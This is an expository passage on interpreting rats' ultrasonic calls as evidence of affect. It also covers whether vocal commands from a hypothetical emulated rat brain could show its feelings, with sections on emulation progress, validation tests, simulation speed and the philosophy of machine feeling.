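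Laplagne and Costa's rats made about 19 more calls for every metre they travelled when another rat was nearby. A social theory predicts this, but so does an affect theory if rats enjoy company. A better test would use a listener that the caller dislikes, such as a rat that has repeatedly beaten it. The caller should make fewer 50-kHz calls near that rat if the calls only express positive affect, but it might make more if rats also use them to placate or keep track of each other.

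Calls may well both express feeling and communicate with other rats, so the same feeling can produce different numbers of calls in different company. Comparisons are most reliable when the rats have the same companions, housing and opportunity to move, and differ only in the treatment.

### Interpreting a recording

The table is a starting point for interpreting common patterns. It applies best to patterns that recur in several rats, because a single call is weak evidence. Drugs can also alter the calls without a matching change in reward, so drugged animals need a separate test of reward.

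| Pattern | What it supports | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many FM 50-kHz calls, especially trills | excited anticipation, often of play or company | running and jumping; the presence or smell of other rats; whether something unpleasant has just ended; whether the rat will approach or work for the event |
| Many flat 50-kHz calls | contact with other rats, recent separation or eating, with little evidence of valence | when a companion left; whether food is available; which rat is calling; whether a fight is starting |
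| Long 22-kHz calls | anxiety about a threat, if the rat has not just mated | ejaculation in the past few minutes; a barrier to a mate; unfamiliar handling; freezing; calls that start near 45 kHz and drop |
| Long, nearly constant calls near 44 kHz | a negative state during repeated or prolonged threat | duration above 150 ms; earlier 22-kHz calls from the same rat; freezing; the shape on the spectrogram |
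| Silence | very little, since rats may be silent when calm, asleep, frightened or in pain | breathing and posture; signs of injury or sedation; whether the same rat calls in other tests; whether the microphone works |

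## Whether an emulated rat's motor output could reveal its feelings

Researchers may one day want to judge how an emulated rat is faring. An *emulation* is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If an emulated rat brain produced the commands that make a living rat call, those commands might carry the same information about feeling as the calls do. Nobody has emulated a rat, so the case for this rests partly on experiments with rats and simpler models and partly on inference.

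### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match an animal's outputs, while an emulation has to match them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

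A simulated rat might produce 50-kHz calls during tickling because its training recordings contained them, whereas an emulated rat should produce them because tickling had changed the same circuits as in a living rat.

Emulation has come furthest in small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called *connectomes*, for the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a female's connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected that model to a simulated body, and the virtual fly walked to food, groomed itself and ate.

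Mammalian brains are much harder to map. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The checking estimate may already be out of date, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have brought the cost of checking close to the cost of imaging.

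Researchers have built large models of mammalian cortex without a complete map of its wiring. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the supercomputer Fugaku. The nearest thing to an emulated rat is the Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. The project worked out most of the wiring by assuming that neurons connect where their branches come close together, then removing connections until the density matched real tissue.

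Neither is an emulation of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve that term for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons, and a mouse has about 70 million. Most models also leave out *neuromodulation*, the slower chemical signalling by which dopamine and similar substances change how whole circuits behave. Shiu's fly model, for example, treats dopamine neurons as if they simply excited their neighbours. This is a serious gap for studying affect, because much of the evidence about rat calls involves dopamine, opioids and acetylcholine.

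### Treating an emulated rat as if it might feel

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain. He proposes that people assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example of pinching an emulated animal's tail, and advises people to be "better safe than sorry" and avoid causing it pain.

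The principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and a laboratory can follow it without assuming that an emulation feels anything. But the laboratory still needs a way to tell when an emulated rat is in a state that would be bad for a living one. It can't judge this from the experimenter's intentions alone, since even tickling puts some rats in a bad state.

Following the principle also makes testing harder. To find out whether an emulated rat gives 22-kHz calls when threatened, researchers have to threaten it. A summary of Sandberg's talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice* (2015), suggests that if an experiment is too painful for a biological animal, it may also be too painful for its emulation. Researchers could therefore start with tickling and rewarding stimulation, and use threats only if the model passes those tests.

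### Three ways to build it

The most complete design is a whole emulated brain inside a simulated body with lungs and a larynx. Motor neurons would close the simulated vocal folds and contract the abdominal muscles, and the program would calculate the whistled call from the jet of air in the larynx. Researchers could then analyse the sound with the software they use for living rats. The brain would also receive touch and breathing signals from the body, which matters because rats call during particular movements and phases of breathing.

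This design needs an accurate model of the rat's anatomy as well as its brain. An error in the size of the larynx would shift the pitch of every call, even if the emulated brain sent exactly the right commands.

A second option is to emulate the brain without a body and read its commands to the vocal muscles. A model of the whole brain would include the neurons that control the larynx but not the spinal neurons that control the abdominal muscles, so for those muscles researchers would have to read the signals travelling down to the spinal cord. They could count a call whenever the model sent commands to close the vocal folds and force air out at the same time.

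If an emulated rat produced vocal motor commands but no sound, researchers might sort the commands by length, which would separate long 22-kHz calls from most 50-kHz calls. This would also correctly group the 44-kHz calls of repeatedly shocked rats with alarm calls. But researchers could not distinguish flat calls from trills this way unless they also knew how the vocal muscles control pitch.

An emulated brain without a body might also be in an unusual state, because it would receive no touch, warmth or signals from the lungs unless the researchers supplied them. If it called constantly, they would need to check whether the missing signals were the cause before drawing conclusions about an experiment.

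A third design starts from behaviour instead of anatomy. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) used an artificial neural network to control a realistic rat body in a physics simulator. According to an earlier conference abstract, *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across natural behavior* (Aldarondo, 2022), they trained the network to imitate the recorded movements of real rats, and it could also imitate examples outside its training data.

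Activity in the virtual rodent's network predicted activity in two movement-related regions of real rats' brains, the motor cortex and part of the striatum, better than any feature of the rats' movements did. So a network trained only to imitate behaviour can develop some of the same internal structure as a brain. But that structure concerns how to move a body. Nothing in the training required a state that was good or bad for the animal, and the network does not copy any particular rat's brain. If researchers added recorded calls to its training, it would probably learn when rats call without needing whatever causes the calls in real rats.

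### Calls the model learned and calls it did not

Suppose researchers train a model on recordings of tickled rats, including their calls, and the model then calls when they tickle it. It might have developed something like a rat's positive state, or it might only have learned that calls go with tickling. Models with and without the state might call at similar rates because both learned from the same recordings. If the rates were, say, 80% with the state and 75% without it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, and the call would be almost worthless as evidence of the state.

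If the researchers never used calls to build or adjust the model, there is much less reason to expect a model without the state to call at the right moments. If it did so only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 0.80/0.05 = 16. The ratio depends on how the model came to produce the calls, which could sound identical in both cases.

In Shiu's fly model, the researchers adjusted a single number, the overall strength of the synapses, until activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The feeding neuron's response to sugar is therefore not evidence that the model is right. But they then used the model to predict what would happen when they activated or silenced other neurons, including some in a separate grooming circuit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons with experiments. This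 is good evidence that wiring alone can predict some behaviour, though it would be weaker if most of the comparisons had the same answer, such as "no effect".

A model of fly courtship is a closer parallel to rat calls, because male flies sing by vibrating their wings. Cowley and colleagues recorded 459 courting pairs, silencing different types of visual neuron in the males, and trained a network to predict the males' movements and songs. Whenever they had silenced a type of neuron in a male, they switched off the matching unit in the network. The network's songs are weak evidence about its inner workings, because songs were part of its training. The 35% correlation between its units and the activity of real neurons is better evidence, because the researchers had not used that activity in training.

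Even an accurate brain model can produce meaningless behaviour if researchers train the connection between the brain and the body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this by attaching a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, rewarding it for copying real flies. The fly's body walked very realistically, although the worm has no legs and only 302 neurons.

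Brunton and colleagues did not train the worm's neurons. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the network between brain and body. Similarly, if researchers trained a network to turn a rat's brainstem activity into realistic calls, the calls might reflect that network's training, even if the brain model was never trained on recorded calls.

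Eon's virtual fly has a related weakness. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company reads only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the fly's brain to its body. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a body can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into something that looks like behaviour.

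Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for studying where the fly goes, but it would not work for judging feelings from an emulated rat's calls. If engineers linked the model's dopamine neurons to a ready-made 50-kHz sound, each call would show only that those neurons had fired, which the engineers could have read directly from the neurons.

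A call from an emulation is therefore much stronger evidence if the researchers didn't use calls to fit any part of the model, and if the call arises through the same chain of causes as in a rat, from the circuits involved in affect to the brainstem and then the muscles. Researchers can easily break the first condition by accident. If they discard ten silent versions of a model and keep the one that calls, they have used calls to select it, even if they never trained it on recordings.

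The table separates the parts of this argument that experiments support from those that are still inference.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Rats' calls carry some information about affect, with known exceptions | supported by experiments on rats |
| A model can behave realistically for the wrong reasons | shown by Brunton and colleagues |
| A model built from wiring can predict behaviour it was not fitted to | shown for feeding and grooming in flies |
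| An emulated rat would call through the same causes as a living one | untested assumption |
| Its calls would then be about as informative as a living rat's | inference from the steps above |
| The emulation would feel something | not something its output can show |

### Repeating the rat experiments in the model

Doubts about whether the model is accurate weaken every call it makes. Suppose a faithful emulation calls with probability $s$ when it is in a positive state and $f$ when it is not, just as a rat does. An unfaithful one calls with probability $b$ whatever its state. If the chance that the emulation is faithful is $q$, the likelihood ratio of a call is

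$$LR=\frac{qs+(1-q)b}{qf+(1-q)b}$$

With the invented figures $s=0.8$, $f=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, the ratio is 8 if the emulation is certainly faithful, 6.25 if $q$ is 0.9 and 2.75 if $q$ is 0.5. On these figures, a call from an emulation can never be better evidence than a call from a rat, and it becomes nearly as good only as confidence in the model grows.

Researchers could build that confidence by repeating, on the model, the experiments that tested the calls in rats. They would first finish the model without using calls, then publish what they expected from each test, including how large an effect would count as a match, and then run the tests. Fixing the predictions beforehand would stop them from adjusting the model after each failure until it appeared to pass.

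| Test | Prediction from rats | What the model must include |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulate reward regions | calls mostly at sites the emulation will work to stimulate | the ability to learn a new response |
| Remove dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area | fewer FM calls, with movement largely unchanged | realistic dopamine signalling |
| Silence the thalamic relay for touch | much slower approach to the hand, but no fall in calling | separate pathways for touch |
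| Give amphetamine, then morphine on another day | more calls after amphetamine only | the molecules on which each drug acts |
| Apply carbachol near the front of the hypothalamus | 22-kHz calls | acetylcholine receptors |
| Show a cat and then remove it | 22-kHz calls that continue after it has gone | internal states that outlast their cause |

Researchers could not run most of these tests on current models. Electron microscopes reveal a brain's wiring but little about its receptors, so a connectome alone does not show where a drug would act. Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. A rat model with the same gaps could not learn to press a lever or to prefer the place where someone had tickled it. The affective bias test would also be impossible because it depends on memory. A model without learning might still produce calls,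 but researchers would have no independent measure to compare them with.

This kind of test has a small precedent in a rat model. The Blue Brain researchers suppressed chosen neurons in their simulated cortex and reproduced results that other scientists had obtained by silencing neurons in living animals with light. This does not prove that the model works as a real cortex does, because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, different combinations of settings can produce similar overall activity, so a model that matches some experiments may still have errors that matter elsewhere.

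An emulation would also allow cleaner experiments than a living rat. Researchers could delete only the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which an electric current cannot do. They could then run the same saved copy of the emulation with and without the damage, keeping everything else the same. Any difference in calling would come from the damage.

However, copies make it easy to exaggerate the evidence. A thousand runs of one emulation still provide data on only one rat, so showing that a method works in general would require emulations of many animals.

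Some rats consistently call more than others, which suggests another test. Mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so researchers would have to record each rat's calls beforehand. They could hide the recordings from the people building the emulations, then check whether each emulation called about as often as the rat it was based on. A generic rat model would fail this test even if it produced realistic calls on average.

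The exceptions are also useful tests. A model that called more after every rewarding drug would fit a simple theory of pleasure but not the behaviour of rats. It would be much more convincing if it stayed quiet after morphine even though its builders hadn't designed it to.

The tests also need controls that ought to fail. Researchers could shuffle the model's connections while keeping the same number of neurons and synapses, or replace the simulated brain with random noise. If the simulated body still produced calls at the right times, the result would be due to the body or the test. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that researchers must also compare the model's internal activity with recordings from living brains, because checking outputs alone would miss any mistake that doesn't affect the outputs.

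Ten yes-or-no predictions would make a reasonable start. A model that was only guessing, with an even chance of getting each one right, would get at least nine right about 1% of the time:

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}\approx 0.011$$

This assumes the tests are independent. Three experiments that all depended on the same dopamine circuit would be closer to one test than to three.

### Silence, exceptions and the wrong clock

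An emulation may be silent because it lacks the parts it needs to call. The Fugaku and Blue Brain models contain only cortex and lack the midbrain and brainstem regions that drive a rat's larynx, so neither could call in any state. Since rats can play without a cortex, a model of the cortex alone may also lack much of what produces the playful state.

An emulation that cannot call will be silent whether its state is good or bad, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Researchers should confirm that an emulation can call before treating its silence as even weak evidence. One check would be to stimulate its periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that helps control vocalisation, and see whether the commands reach the larynx.

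An emulated rat could also vocalize for reasons unrelated to affect. An unstable model might develop something like a seizure, with waves of activity that trigger the vocal muscles along with all the others. Recording the commands to the legs and jaw at the same time would help detect this.

A perfect emulation would reproduce every ambiguity in the calls of living rats. A male would make 22-kHz calls after mating, companions would affect how much a rat called, and many frightened rats would stay silent. Better engineering cannot remove these problems, because a model without them would be a less accurate copy. But a computer could keep a complete record of what had just happened to the emulated rat, which would make some of these exceptions easier to recognise.

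Emulations also raise a problem that living rats do not, because a computer need not run them at normal speed. If a model runs at $k$ times normal speed, then

$$\text{calls per clock minute}=k\times\text{calls per simulated minute}$$

An emulation that runs at 50 times normal speed and makes 10 calls per simulated minute makes 500 per minute on the laboratory clock. Someone who compared that figure with recordings of living rats might conclude that the emulation was extremely excited, when its call rate in simulated time was modest.

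Slow models cause the opposite error. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the Fugaku model needs about 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity. At that speed, a lively rat making 10 calls per simulated minute would call about once every three real minutes, and an observer might think it was nearly silent.

Pitch and duration change as well if the program plays the sound in clock time. At 44% of normal speed, a 50-kHz call lasting 40 ms would come out at 22 kHz and last about 91 ms, so a detector could label it a short 22-kHz call. The solution is to record the simulated time of every command and calculate all rates, pitches and durations from those times.

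Speed also affects how much harm an experimenter could do. An emulated rat left in a frightening situation during an eight-hour overnight run at 50 times normal speed would spend nearly 17 simulated days there. If an emulation feels anything, its experience probably follows simulated time, although nobody can currently test this. If so, an alarm that stopped the program after a certain number of 22-kHz calls would be more useful than a daily check.

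Fifty times normal speed may be unrealistic for a large brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that human emulations might reach about five times normal speed. A rat's brain is far smaller, so its emulation might run faster. But an unadjusted call rate would be badly wrong even at five times normal speed.

### Why not read the neurons directly?

Researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a living brain at once, but in an emulation they could read every neuron at every moment. Inferring feelings from a few commands to the larynx might then seem unnecessarily indirect, like judging a computer's temperature from its fan noise when it has a built-in thermometer.

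Nobody has found a neuron whose firing measures how good or bad an animal feels. Dopamine neurons are the obvious candidates, but rats that received light to activate these neurons eventually stopped calling while they kept working for more light. Knowing exactly when the neurons fired would not show whether the light was still pleasant at that point.

Researchers would therefore need a *decoder*, a program that learns which patterns of neural activity go with which states. To train one, they would need examples labelled "positive" or "negative" using something other than the neural activity itself. They could base the labels on the rat's situation, what it works for or avoids, its choices in the affective bias test, or its calls, though all of these are imperfect.

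A decoder can become more accurate than its labels if their errors are random. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random. With enough examples, the decoder could still learn the true distinction, and it would then disagree with the wrong labels. It cannot correct consistent errors this way. If researchers labelled every 22-kHz call negative, the decoder would learn to class males that make these calls after mating as distressed, whether or not they were.

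Combining several kinds of label would help, because calls and place preferences are misleading in different circumstances. Researchers could also train a decoder partly on recordings from living rats and apply it to the matching neurons in an emulation. This would be reasonable only if the emulated neurons behaved like the living ones, so the emulation would still have to pass the tests of its internal activity.

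The objection is right that calls should not be the only measure. A good decoder could detect states in which rats are often silent, such as resting contentment or severe pain. But calls would still be useful for checking the decoder, provided researchers left them and the activity of the neurons that produce them out of its training. Otherwise the decoder might just learn to detect calls, and its agreement with them would not show that it could detect feelings.

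### Whether anything is felt

Even if an emulation were fully validated, we would still not know whether it feels anything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes the philosophical assumptions behind the hope that it would have feelings. One is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state depends on how it responds to inputs, interacts with other states and affects behaviour. If functionalism is right, a program with the same causal organisation as a rat's brain would have the same mental states.

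Chomanski also reports an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A program would calculate those conversions without physically carrying them out, so if the objection is right, it could make every call at the right moment and feel nothing.

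No experiment on the emulation's output could distinguish between these views. Both predict the same calls, lever presses and place preferences from a perfect emulation, so observing any of these gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Reading all its simulated neurons would not help either, because both views also predict the same activity there.

Scientists face a version of this problem with living rats, but rats share kinds of cells, chemistry and evolutionary history with people, who can report their feelings. An emulated rat would have the organisation of a rat's brain but no living cells, so anyone who thinks the cells matter has another reason for doubt.

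The calls of an emulated rat could therefore be evidence, at most, of affect in the sense that does not require conscious feeling. If a well-tested emulation gave long 22-kHz calls, a laboratory following Sandberg's principle would still stop what it was doing, much as it should with a living rat, without first settling whether the emulation could suffer.
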